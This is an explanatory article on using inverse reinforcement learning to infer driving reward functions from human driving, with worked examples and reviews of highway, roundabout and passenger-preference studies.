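# Learning driving reward functions from human driving so that automated vehicles behave naturally in traffic

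## How a reward function is inferred from human driving

Automated vehicles, in which software makes the driving decisions, share public roads with drivers, cyclists and pedestrians who expect cars to move the way people drive them. One way to meet that expectation is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Engineers use recordings of people driving to infer what the drivers were trading off, then build the same trade-offs into the vehicle's software. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function that scores behaviour, and a program finds the highest-scoring behaviour by trial and error. IRL instead infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell introduced the problem in its modern form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and driving soon became one of its standard examples.

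When a car from the next lane moves into the gap ahead on a motorway, the driver behind can brake and drop well back, ease off the accelerator and let the gap reopen slowly, or hold speed and accept a short gap for a while. Braking loses time and jolts the passengers. Holding speed avoids both but leaves less room if the car in front stops. Most drivers decide in about a second and could not say afterwards how many seconds of delay they would have accepted for an extra metre of gap.

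Software needs that exchange rate in numbers. The part of the software that chooses is the planner, and it chooses among trajectories, which are sequences of positions and speeds over the next few seconds. A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory, such as its delay, its smallest gap or its jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). A reward function turns the features into a single score, higher being better; with the sign reversed, engineers call it a cost function. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

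r = w · f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Here f is the list of features and w is the list of weights. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) describes the usual planning problem, in which the planner looks for the accelerations and steering commands with the lowest total cost. Hard limits require the vehicle to obey its own dynamics, keep within its range of speeds and controls, and stay out of occupied space. The weights determine whatever these limits do not, which in the cut-in is nearly everything.

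Engineers used to choose the weights by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described this as tweaking the reward until the behaviour looked right, and admitted that they could drive competently but could not write down a reward for driving well. A motorway merge shows why such a reward is hard to write down. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a designer who gives +1 to any action that brings the merging car's speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 to any action that does the opposite. This rule covers speed matching but not keeping a safe distance from the cars ahead and behind, so the designer adds terms for those distances and then has to balance them against the speed term.

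### Copying actions, and how small errors grow

The most direct way to use recordings of human driving is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to copy a driver's actions without inferring a reward. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes the data as pairs of a state (sensor readings and the car's speed) and an action (steering, throttle, brake). Training minimises the average difference between the model's action and the driver's. The result is a policy, a rule that takes a state and returns an action.

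When the policy drives, small errors can compound. Suppose it steers slightly wrong and the car drifts twenty centimetres towards the lane line. Attentive drivers seldom drift that far, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover, and the policy's next action is less reliable. A poor action takes the car further out, where there are even fewer examples.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy that errs with probability ε on the states the expert visited can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own driving. The bound grows with the square of T because the car can make its first mistake at any of the T steps, and every step after that may also go wrong once the car has left familiar states. At ten decisions a second, a minute of driving is 600 steps. With an error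 rate of one in a thousand, multiplying the rate by the number of steps gives 0.6 mistakes, while the bound is 360. This is the worst case, but in some problems the number of mistakes does grow quadratically.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learned policy drives, the expert labels the states it reached with the actions he or she would have taken, and the policy trains again on the enlarged dataset. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover from the policy's errors within a few steps. They tested the method on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros. DAgger is difficult to apply to real traffic because it needs an expert to label new states, which an archive of motorway recordings can't provide.

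This difficulty persists. *LEAD* (2025), which trains driving policies in simulation, attributes much of the remaining gap between its policy and its expert to compounding errors and failures to recover after leaving the route. The difficulty also distorts evaluation. An open-loop test compares a planned trajectory with a recording without executing the plan, whereas in a closed-loop test the policy's actions affect the situations it faces next. According to *LaWanle* (2026), the two kinds of test rank planners differently on the nuPlan planning benchmark. *LaWanle*'s own training still relies on DAgger and demonstrations of recovery.

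Inferring a reward does not by itself solve this problem. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that where actions are continuous, as steering angles are, error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that damp out disturbances on their own. The theorem holds for smooth, deterministic policies produced by any algorithm, explicitly including IRL that has no further contact with the environment. However, the proof assumes that the learner does not know the dynamics, and a vehicle's planner normally contains a good model of how the vehicle responds to its controls (though a much worse one of how other drivers will respond to the vehicle). Simchowitz and colleagues also found that plain cloning avoids the problem when the recorded driving is varied enough, and that policies which commit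 to several actions at a time can avoid it too.

The advantage of a learned reward is that the planner can use it to score new trajectories from the car's current position. If the car is twenty centimetres off line, the trajectories that lead back to the middle of the lane score best, whether or not any recorded driver was ever in that spot. A cloned policy would have to extrapolate from the recorded driving. More broadly, Arora and Doshi note that a small change in the environment can make a policy useless while the reward function remains valid. Traffic changes all the time, and Abbeel and Ng observed that retracing an expert's path down a highway would fail because the other cars are never in the same places twice.

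### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng's method assumes that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights w*. The list μ contains the driver's total for each feature over a drive, with later moments counted slightly less, averaged over many drives. The driver's average total reward is then w*·μ, and a second policy with totals μ′ earns w*·μ′. If the weights have length at most 1, the difference, w*·(μ − μ′), is at most the distance between μ and μ′. A policy whose feature totals are within ε of the driver's therefore earns within ε of the driver's reward. The method relies on this guarantee, which holds for any such w* and so doesn't require finding the weights.

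The search for such a policy starts with an arbitrary policy and proceeds in rounds. In each round, the algorithm computes the weights under which the human outscores every policy collected so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. The search ends when no weights give the human a margin above ε.

Abbeel and Ng tested reward inference on a simulated highway, where the car moved at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other cars. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, from a "nice" one that put avoiding collisions first to a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies reproduced all five styles, but the researchers could judge this only by eye because they had no true reward to score the policies against.

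However, a policy can match a driver's averages without driving like that driver. Suppose a driver always keeps a two-second gap, while a policy flips a coin at the start of each trip to decide whether to keep a one-second or three-second gap throughout. If the gap itself is the feature, their averages are the same and both meet the guarantee, even though the policy follows the car in front more closely than the driver does on about half its trips. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can produce this kind of behavior because it chooses randomly among its collection of policies at the start of each trip, unless a person picks one.

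### Many rewards fit the same driving

The weights are harder to determine than the behaviour because more than one reward function can explain the same driving. For example, a reward function that gives every trajectory the same score makes every trajectory optimal, including the one the human chose, so it fits any recorded driving. Mathematicians call a problem ill-posed when the data do not single out one answer, as here.

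Even if constant rewards are ruled out, many sensible rewards can explain the same choice. Suppose the planner in the cut-in has three candidate trajectories, each with features (delay, risk). Trajectory A brakes and drops well back (2, 0.5), B eases off (1, 1), and C holds speed (0, 3). The human chose B. If people always choose the trajectory with the highest reward, any pair of negative weights explains this choice as long as delay counts for more than half as much as risk and less than twice as much.

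That range matters when the situation changes. Suppose one driver weights delay at 1.8 and risk at 1, and another weights them at 0.6 and 1. Both choose B after the cut-in. Behind a slow lorry, where they can either wait (3, 0.5) or overtake (1, 2), the first driver overtakes and the second waits. An engineer who has only recordings of cut-ins has no grounds for choosing between the two sets of weights, yet that choice determines what the vehicle does behind the lorry. A recording of the lorry encounter would narrow the range. Waiting, for example, would imply that delay counts for less than three quarters as much as risk.

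In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) treat ambiguity about the reward as the central difficulty of the field. Many rewards fit the expert's policy, even when that policy is known perfectly, and they lead to different behaviour in new surroundings. Some existing methods pick one of these rewards arbitrarily. Others plan for the worst one, which Lazzati and Metelli consider likely to be too cautious. They prefer methods that average over all of them, but averaging requires a prior assumption about which rewards are likely, and the recordings cannot provide it.

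### The maximum entropy model

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the assumption that people always choose the best trajectory. They instead fitted a probability distribution over all trajectories. As in Abbeel and Ng's method, its average features must equal the human's. Many distributions meet that condition, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, H = −Σ P log P, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the trajectories. This choice adds no preference among trajectories beyond what is needed to match the recorded averages.

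The form of the answer follows in a few lines. Write τ for a trajectory and f̃ for the human's average features. The task is to maximise H subject to Σ P(τ)f(τ) = f̃ and Σ P(τ) = 1. Attach a multiplier to each constraint, w for the features and λ for the total, and set the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero:

−log P(τ) − 1 + w·f(τ) + λ = 0

So log P(τ) equals w·f(τ) plus a constant, and therefore

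P(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Σ exp(r(τ′)), with r = w·f

where the sum runs over every available trajectory τ′. The multipliers turn out to be the weights of the reward function. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and a trajectory's chance rises exponentially with its reward. Some later planners put a neural network in place of the weighted sum and keep the exponential rule.

The maximum entropy model assigns probability to whole trajectories, so equally good routes are equally likely. Suppose three equally good routes connect two places, and two of them share their first turn. Under the maximum entropy model, each route has a probability of one third. A model that assigns probability turn by turn gives one half to the route with its own first turn and one quarter to each of the other two, only because of where the roads fork. In such a model, the best route may not be the most likely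 one.

To fit the weights, one maximises the probability of what the human did. For a single recorded trajectory with features f_H, the logarithm of that probability is w·f_H − log Σ exp(w·f(τ)). Differentiating with respect to w gives

gradient = f_H − Σ P(τ)f(τ)

which is the human's features minus the features the model expects. If the model expects more risk than the human took, the risk weight goes down, and the adjustments stop when the two sides agree. In a setting where each action has one definite outcome, the function being climbed has no false peaks, so small steps uphill suffice.

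The sum over trajectories takes the most computation because the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every trajectory by making two passes over the map, one backward from the destination and one forward from the start. A planner that considers only a limited set of candidate trajectories can sum over them directly.

They tested the method on route choice, not steering. They collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, modelled the city as some 300,000 road segments, and learned weights for 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4 per cent for predicting the fastest route and 77.7 per cent for the best rival IRL method. Because the margin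 over the rival is small, the results are better evidence for learning drivers' preferences in general than for this particular method. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a later, much larger Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, that improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

### One update worked by hand

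In the cut-in example, the weights start at −1 for delay and −1 for risk, so the rewards of A, B and C are −2.5, −2 and −3. Their exponentials are 0.082, 0.135 and 0.050, which add up to 0.267. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the probabilities of A, B and C.

| Trajectory | Delay | Risk | Reward at the start | Probability before | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
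| A, brake and drop back | 2 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| B, ease off (the human's choice) | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| C, hold speed | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The model's expected delay is the average of 2, 1 and 0 under these probabilities, about 1.12. Its expected risk is about 1.22. The human's trajectory has a delay of 1 and a risk of 1, so the gradient is about (−0.12, −0.22). A step of size 1 moves the weights to about (−1.12, −1.22) and raises B's probability from 0.51 to 0.54. The risk weight moves further because the model overestimated risk by more than delay. B's gain comes from C, and A also gains a little.

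A constant reward is no longer an adequate explanation, because it gives each of the three trajectories a probability of one third and so fits the human's choice of B worse than the weights above. The rewards are still not uniquely determined, since adding the same number to all three does not change the probabilities.

If the step is repeated on this one recording, the weights never converge. They keep growing, and the model becomes more and more certain of B, as if the driver would never choose anything else. More recordings solve this problem. Suppose the same driver met the same cut-in ten times and chose A three times, B six times and C once. The average features are then 1.2 for delay and 1.05 for risk, and the weights converge to about (−1.52, −1.66), where the model reproduces those frequencies exactly. The overall size of the weights now also measures how consistently the driver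 picks the better option. When there are few recordings, engineers add a penalty on large weights.

### Random slips and systematic mistakes

The exponential rule is also a theory of human error, in which mistakes are rarer the more reward they lose. A trajectory whose reward is one unit lower is less likely by a factor of about 2.7, and one whose reward is three units lower by a factor of about 20. This is a reasonable account of inattention or an unsteady foot. Economists arrived at the same formula but, as Rawat and Rust explain, they assume that people choose the best option using information that the observer lacks. For example, a driver who brakes for no visible reason may have seen brake lights three cars ahead. This interpretation is a useful caution when training an automated vehicle, because some of what looks like noise in the recordings may be good driving in response to something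 that nobody recorded.

Neither reading covers a driver who is wrong in the same direction every time. For example, a driver might dislike delay and risk equally, with weights of −1 and −1, but misjudge short gaps and take the risk of C to be 1 when it is really 3. This driver would hold speed in about 63 per cent of cut-ins. Fitting the maximum entropy model to those choices with the true risk values gives weights of about −0.33 for delay and *plus* 0.33 for risk, so the misjudgement appears as a preference for risk. Because the model reproduces the driver's frequencies exactly, nothing in the data would alert the engineer to the error. A planner with these weights would treat a smaller gap as a benefit in itself.

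When a driver creates danger unintentionally, the inferred weights look the same as they would for a driver who wanted it. In Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" style, where the demonstrator rammed other cars on purpose, the learned weight on collisions was +0.23, compared with −0.08 in the "nice" style. The positive weight was correct in that case because their method guarantees a policy that does about as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standard.

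A richer model could include people's misperception of gaps, but researchers would have to specify in advance how people misperceive them, because IRL can only infer what people want from what they do by inverting an assumed relation between the two. More recordings of the same drivers do not help, because they repeat the error, but a check that is independent of the recordings does. According to Hu and colleagues, developers in the field mostly use learned methods only for higher-level choices and keep conventional planning underneath as a safety layer.

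### Human-like, predictable, legible, acceptable

If the fit goes well, the vehicle drives much as the recorded people did. It then has human-likeness, meaning that its trajectory matches what a human did, or would do, in the same situation. For example, it eases off after a cut-in, as the recorded driver did. The fitting procedure measures only human-likeness, so the vehicle's behaviour has other desirable properties only to the extent that the recorded drivers' behaviour happened to have them.

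Movement is predictable to the extent that it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. For example, when a car indicates for a motorway exit half a kilometre ahead, drivers behind expect it to move across and slow down on the slip road. If it first slows sharply in the through lane, it is not predictable, even though those drivers know where it is going.

Legibility is how quickly and correctly an observer can infer a vehicle's goal, which researchers can express as a formula over the observer's changing guesses. A pedestrian at a crossing can tell sooner that an approaching car will stop if the car starts to slow earlier than its brakes require. Many human drivers brake late and hard at the same crossing, so a vehicle could be more legible there if it drove less like them.

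Acceptability is whether other road users judge the behaviour to be safe, fair and tolerable. For example, human drivers pass long exit queues and cut in at the front every day. Everyone in the queue can see what these drivers are trying to do, but still resents it.

A vehicle can drive naturally and still be unsafe. If it follows half a second behind the car in front, it may match the local drivers exactly and surprise none of them, but it will not have enough room to stop.

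Hu and colleagues count personalisation for the user among the marks of a mature system, and they also warn that unpredictable automated vehicles disrupt the traffic around them. Passengers and surrounding drivers can therefore want different things from the reward function. When a person drives, the one who bears the delay also decides how much room to leave others, and the recording reflects that trade-off. In an automated vehicle, a passenger who is late for a train may ask for a brisker ride, which in the cut-in example means a heavier weight on delay and more trajectories like C. The driver who has just moved in ahead then has a car close behind but had no say in the weights. The reward function accounts for that driver only through the features its engineers thought to include.

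## Learning individual drivers' styles from demonstrations and highway recordings

Because most passengers can drive but few could name the weights they want, Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015) proposed in *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* that the owner drive the car by hand for a while and let the software infer the weights. They represented a trajectory as a spline, a chain of polynomial curves that join smoothly end to end, and scored it with a cost function based on features such as acceleration, jerk, speed and distance to other cars. An optimiser adjusts the spline to minimise its cost under the current weights. The program then compares the features of this trajectory with those of the owner's driving, changes the weights to reduce the difference, and runs the optimiser again.

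The maximum entropy model requires the average features of all possible trajectories, which is hard to compute because a spline can take infinitely many shapes. Kuderer and colleagues used the features of the single best trajectory instead. This substitution causes two problems in the cut-in example, where a driver can brake (A), ease off (B) or hold speed (C). With weights of −1 on delay and −1 on risk, B is already the best trajectory. If the driver chose B, the difference in features is zero and learning stops immediately, even though many other weights would also make B the best. If the driver chose A three times, B six times and C once, the average features match none of the three trajectories, so the difference is never zero and the weights keep changing.

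Splines make a driver's average behavior easier to match, because some spline usually comes close to it. The model then treats a driver whose behavior varies as one who always drives in that average way. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that assuming a single optimum is too strong, since people often drive less than optimally and may have several equally good options.

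A narrower task gives a better idea of how closely a demonstration can capture one person's driving. Gu, Dolan and Lee, in *Human-like Planning of Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Vehicles*, had four people steer a real car around obstacles in a single-lane corridor on a closed course. Each person drove each layout four times, and the researchers merged the four runs into one smoothed demonstration. Their planner weighed five features: distance from the centre of the lane, closeness to obstacles, and three measures of how sharply the car swerved. Separate limits on acceleration determined its speed. With a single obstacle, the fitted planner's path came within 0.12 metres of the driver's on average, and its speed within 0.23 metres per second.

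The same weights did much worse on a new layout with two obstacles on the same side, even though it called for a similar manoeuvre. The path error rose to 0.49 metres and the speed error to 3.4 metres per second, or about 12 km/h. Gu and colleagues attributed this to the natural variability of human driving and to overfitting, and concluded that they needed more data.

### Thirty candidates in place of infinitely many

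Highway recordings cover far more drivers than demonstrations do, and those drivers aren't performing a task for a researcher. Huang and colleagues used NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), a public dataset of American traffic. Their excerpt covers 640 metres of US Highway 101 from 7:50 to 8:05 one morning and gives the positions of nearly 3,000 vehicles ten times a second.

To make the sum over trajectories manageable, they assumed that a driver considers only a handful of plans, anticipates how each would turn out, and picks among them as the maximum entropy model describes. For each five-second scene, their program first lists the car's possible final lanes and speeds. The car can end in its present lane or the lane on either side, at a speed from 5 metres per second below its present speed to 5 above, in steps of 1. Three lanes and eleven speeds give at most 33 candidates.

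The program then draws a smooth curve to each target. Along the road, the curve has to satisfy five conditions: the position, speed and acceleration at the start, and the speed and acceleration at the end. A fourth-degree polynomial has five coefficients, so the conditions determine it completely. Across the road, the final position is a sixth condition, which calls for a fifth-degree polynomial. For a car that starts at a steady speed v₀ and wants to change it by Δv, the speed after t seconds works out as

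v(t) = v₀ + Δv(3s² − 2s³), with s = t/5

A car slowing from 20 to 15 metres per second over five seconds brakes gently at first, hardest halfway through (at 1.5 m/s²), and then eases off. It covers 87.5 metres in that time, instead of the 100 it would have covered at its original speed.

The sum in the maximum entropy formula now has about thirty terms. The candidates don't depend on the weights, so the program computes their features once and reuses them at every update. Learning one driver's weights from 35 scenes took about 18 minutes. Scoring a new scene took about 30 seconds, which is much too slow for a plan that covers five seconds. However, Huang and colleagues were not aiming for real-time driving and did not process candidates in parallel.

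### What the reward function counts

The reward function has eight features. One is speed, and three measure comfort: acceleration along the road, acceleration across it, and jerk. The risk from the car ahead is e^(−h), where h is the headway, the number of seconds the car would take at its current speed to reach the current position of the car ahead. The risk is 0.05 at a headway of three seconds, 0.14 at two seconds and 0.37 at one second, so each second of lost headway adds more risk than the one before. A matching feature covers the car behind. Another adds up the braking that a candidate would force on other drivers, and the last records whether the candidate ends in a collision.

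Huang and colleagues learned seven of the weights and set the eighth, on collisions, to −10 by hand because the model then fitted better. Recordings help little with this weight because the maximum entropy update follows the gap between the human's features and the model's. Drivers in ordinary traffic don't crash, so the human's collision total is zero, while the model's expected total stays above zero as long as any candidate trajectory ends in a crash. Every update therefore makes the weight more negative until the penalty on large weights, whose size an engineer also chooses, stops it. The recordings show that drivers avoid crashes, but not how much delay a driver would accept to avoid a small chance of one.

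### Neighbours that react

To score a maneuver the driver did not make, such as pulling in front of the surrounding drivers, the program needs information about how they would have responded. A recording shows only how they responded to what the driver did.

Huang and colleagues filled the gap with a simulation. Cars within 50 metres of the car under study repeat their recorded movements unless its candidate trajectory leaves one of them too close to it. The intelligent driver model, a standard car-following formula, then makes the crowded car brake, and the cars behind may have to brake in turn. With the settings they used, the model's desired gap between two cars both travelling at 15 metres per second is about 16 metres. The simulated neighbours can only slow down or speed up, not steer away or change lane.

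The researchers measured error as the distance after five seconds between the driver's real position and the nearest of the model's three most probable candidates. They called this measure "human likeness", although a lower figure means a closer match. They tested 100 vehicles, half of which changed lanes, using both weights fitted to each driver and a single set learned from 150 scenes involving 20 vehicles.

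| Version of the model | Error with personal weights (m) | Error with shared weights (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.07 | 2.68 |
| No feature for braking forced on others | 2.20 | 3.41 |
| Neighbours that never react | 2.15 | 3.17 |
| Neighbours' movements forecast, not taken from the recording | 2.32 | 2.72 |

When the model assumed that neighbouring cars never react, it fit the training scenes slightly better and the test scenes worse. If the surrounding cars can't brake, every merge into a short gap ends in a crash, so the program rules out options that the driver had. Without those options, the driver's choice looks more probable than it was, which makes the learned weights less accurate.

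Leaving out the feature for braking forced on others also raised the error, and by much more with shared weights. Drivers seem to take some account of the inconvenience they cause, or at least this feature helps to predict their behavior.

Two simpler models did considerably worse than either set of weights. The intelligent driver model combined with MOBIL, a rule for deciding when to change lanes, had an error of 4.50 metres, and a model that assumed constant speed had an error of 4.99 metres. However, each of these models made a single prediction, while the learned reward was scored on the best of three. The best of three predictions will usually be closer than a single one, so the comparison favours IRL by an unknown amount. The candidates are also coarsely spaced. Two in the same lane whose final speeds differ by 1 metre per second end up 2.5 metres apart, which is slightly more than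 the error of 2.07 metres.

### Personal weights, or the weights of one minute

The comparison between personal and shared weights is fairer, because both use three guesses. Personal weights cut the error by about 0.6 metres (p < 0.001). Huang and colleagues conclude that drivers have distinct preferences and that a personal reward function captures them.

The way the researchers divided the data allows another explanation. Each vehicle spends 50 to 70 seconds on the recorded stretch of road, and the researchers cut this into 50 five-second scenes. The scenes total more than four minutes, so they must overlap. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring scenes share about four of their five seconds. The researchers trained the model on 35 randomly chosen scenes and tested it on the other 15, so nearly every test scene consists largely of moments that also appear in the training scenes.

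Weights fitted this way can reflect the circumstances of that minute, such as a slow lorry ahead or an unusually crowded lane, as easily as the driver's character. The shared weights are much less likely to do this because they have to fit 20 vehicles at once. Some of the 0.6 metres may well be personal taste, but measuring how much would require data from the same drivers on another day, and this dataset follows each car for only about a minute. Gu and colleagues got poor results on a new layout, even with known drivers and a nearly identical manoeuvre, which is a reason to expect the advantage to shrink.

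The advantage of personal weights over shared weights shrinks when the planner has to forecast the surrounding traffic. In the main test, the simulated neighbours followed their recorded future unless the candidate trajectory disturbed them, but a car on the road cannot know that future. With forecasts instead, the error of the personal weights rose to 2.32 metres while that of the shared weights hardly changed, leaving a difference of about 0.4 metres. Huang and colleagues explain that most drivers' personal weights rely heavily on the risk features, which depend on correctly predicting where other cars will be.

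### Sampling at a roundabout

Polynomial trajectories that end at a grid of speeds and lanes suit a straight highway. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead generates candidate trajectories for roundabouts, where the path bends and the driver must decide whether to yield or go first. The sampler finds several collision-free paths, smooths them into curves a car can follow, and calculates the fastest speeds the car's physical limits allow along each path. It then varies those speeds, separately for yielding and for going first. All the drivers share one reward function.

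Any sampler can distort the probabilities if it produces many near-copies of one manoeuvre. In the cut-in example, B has a probability of 0.51 at the starting weights. If the sample includes A twice, B's probability falls to 0.39, although the driver hasn't changed. Wu and colleagues countered this by sorting the candidates into bins by their features and resampling so that each bin held about the same number. The recorded trajectories then became more probable under the model in both experiments. Position error fell from 0.26 to 0.21 metres for cars driving freely, but did not improve for cars merging into traffic.

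Wu and colleagues also ran the method of Kuderer and colleagues on the same data. For free driving, it took 1,800 minutes to train, compared with 6 for Wu and colleagues' method, because it solves a new optimisation problem after every update. It was also less accurate, with an average error of 0.29 metres against 0.21 for free driving, and 0.14 against 0.07 for merging. A method that used neural networks in place of hand-picked features was off by 3.73 metres in free driving, and by 46.7 metres on roads that were not in its training data. Wu and colleagues suggest that their dataset, with 80 training trajectories for free driving and 150 pairs for merging, was too small for the neural network method.

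These errors are far below those on Highway 101, but the two are not comparable. The roundabout candidates are given the human driver's destination, and their error is averaged over the whole trajectory. The highway model has to predict the destination, and its error is measured at the end of the trajectory, where mistakes are largest.

### What the recordings leave out

NGSIM's positions are noisy, and calculating acceleration from them greatly amplifies the noise. At ten frames a second, a ten-centimetre error in one frame shifts the acceleration calculated from that frame and its two neighbours by 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of free fall. Huang and colleagues smoothed each track by fitting cubic curves to two-second stretches, but the jerk of the recorded trajectories still didn't match that of the smooth candidates. They therefore replaced each human trajectory with a polynomial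 that had the same start and end, so the comfort weights describe a smoothed version of the driving. A driver who is jerky on the pedals and one who is smooth look much the same if they reach the same speed in the same place five seconds later.

Dangerous moments are scarce in both the recordings and the candidates. For a car that starts at a steady speed, the hardest braking in any candidate is 1.5 m/s², whereas an emergency stop on a dry road takes several times that. A reward function learned from such candidates may predict everyday following and lane changes well, but its training never includes ranking an emergency stop against a swerve. Engineers who want the car to handle such situations need another source for how it should behave.

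The hand-picked features cause a different problem, because the weights have to account for everything the driver did using only those features. The recorded stretch of Highway 101 includes an exit, and a driver who means to take it will move to the right whatever the traffic is like. None of the eight features represents a destination, so the fitting procedure would have to attribute the lane change to something else, such as a strong dislike of the car in front or an unusual tolerance for sideways acceleration. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hand-crafted features can't cover everything drivers consider, and suggest using a neural network to learn the reward from raw data. But they chose a weighted sum partly because the driver's preferences can be read off the weights, and a neural network would lose that advantage.

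### Do the weights reveal motives?

Huang and colleagues use the weights to explain why drivers act as they do. In one example, a driver overtakes on the right, which the model had predicted with a probability of nearly 75 per cent. Moving left would have forced the car behind to slow down, and this driver's weights include a large penalty for that, so the researchers describe the driver as unwilling to impose on others. In another, they attribute a driver's decision to stay in lane to a concern for comfort.

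In the swerving experiment, the weights changed more between obstacle layouts than a driver's motives probably would. The first driver's weight on staying near the centre of the lane was 0.10 with one obstacle and 0.48 with two. The fourth driver's limit on sideways acceleration was 3.9 m/s² in the first layout and 0.89 m/s² in the second. Gu and colleagues also found that several sets of weights usually produce exactly the same path. They reported the most even set, which is a sensible convention but is unrelated to what the driver wanted.

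Weights also depend on which candidate paths the sampler generates. At the roundabouts, Wu and colleagues found a weight of 1 on acceleration along the road and only 0.007 on the predicted distance to the other vehicle. They infer that people care most about acceleration, but their sampler had already removed the paths that led to a collision. Among candidates that are all reasonably safe, distance may do little to explain the driver's choice, even if the driver would put it first when a collision was a real risk.

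Some weights do carry over to new places. When Wu and colleagues applied their merging weights to roads with a different layout, the error rose only from 0.066 to 0.072 metres. For free driving it more than tripled, from 0.21 to 0.74 metres, but stayed below that of the other methods. It seems safest to treat learned weights as a summary of what people chose, given a particular list of features and set of candidates. Such a summary can predict well in similar traffic. Huang and colleagues caution that their reward function is tailored to scoring their own candidates and might not work for ordinary reinforcement learning.

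### Whether people want a car that drives as they do

A car that perfectly copies its owner's driving is of little use if the owner dislikes riding in it. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, used a driving simulator to test whether 15 students liked being driven in their own style. The students first drove a 9.6-mile course, then returned at a later date to ride through parts of it as passengers in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery, shuffled the tasks and smoothed the steering so that nobody would recognise their own driving. They scored how defensive each style was using measures such as headway, braking distance and speed in turns.

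Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four tasks, and the preferred styles were on average more defensive than the students' own (p = 0.012). The test overstates the strength of this evidence because it treats about sixty choices as independent when they came from only 15 people. The effect also depended on the task, and was significant in a lane change with a fast car approaching and in a left turn at an intersection. In another lane-change task, several students had driven more cautiously than the defensive car, and on average the students preferred a bolder style. One of them, unaware that the driving was their own, complained that the car left too much room.

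On each task, between 80 and 93 per cent of the students preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46 to 67 per cent were wrong about which style that was. The defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs correlated strongly with that of the style they preferred (r = 0.86) but only moderately with that of their real driving (r = 0.40). Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. People may also enjoy a ride and then credit themselves with driving like that. The students gave both ratings in the same interview, just after the ride, so the results are consistent with either explanation.

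Later work has mostly found the same. A Florida Atlantic University survey of 352 people, reported by Insurance Journal (2021), found that most wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving, though a questionnaire measures what people expect to like, not how they react to a ride. Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, let 14 people adjust an automated car's driving style on a screen while riding in a simulator with a moving cabin. The participants ended up with lower speeds, longer headways, smoother acceleration and a more central lane position than when they drove manually.

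The longer headways are the most convincing of these differences because participants could set following distance on the screen. Smoothness and lane position are weaker evidence of preference, since a computer usually holds the middle of a lane more steadily than a human driver, whatever the settings. Still, the result agrees with that of Basu and colleagues, and it came from people who could choose from a range of settings instead of four ready-made styles.

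*How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?* (Peng, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, a 2018 experiment by Hartwich and colleagues in which drivers aged 25 to 35 were more comfortable with a familiar style, while drivers aged 65 to 84 preferred one faster than their own. A possible reason is that older people slow down to allow for their own reactions and see no need for a computer to do the same. The 27 people over 60 whom Peng and colleagues interviewed after a ride around Delft favoured smooth, cautious driving that anticipates what is ahead. But the "automated" car had a hidden human driver instructed to drive that way, so the passengers had nothing faster to compare it with.

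Human-likeness still has some value to passengers. In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, 24 people in a simulator rated recordings of two human drivers, one defensive and one aggressive, as more comfortable and more natural than a machine-learned controller that drove less like a person. Peng and colleagues report that the defensive recording was the more comfortable of the two. The passengers seem to have wanted a car that drives like a person, preferably a careful one, but not necessarily like themselves.

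For IRL, this means that an owner's own driving may be the wrong training data. Gu and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by asking their four drivers to drive as they would want an automated car to drive. That helps only if people can demonstrate a style they don't normally use, and Basu and colleagues doubt that they can. Among recent systems, *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) still infers a reward model from each user's own trajectories, and tests whether the model distinguishes one person's style from another's. *Drive My Way* (2026) instead combines a long-term profile of the user with instructions in ordinary language, which it translates into weights on safety, efficiency and comfort. Experts review those weights before the system trains on them.

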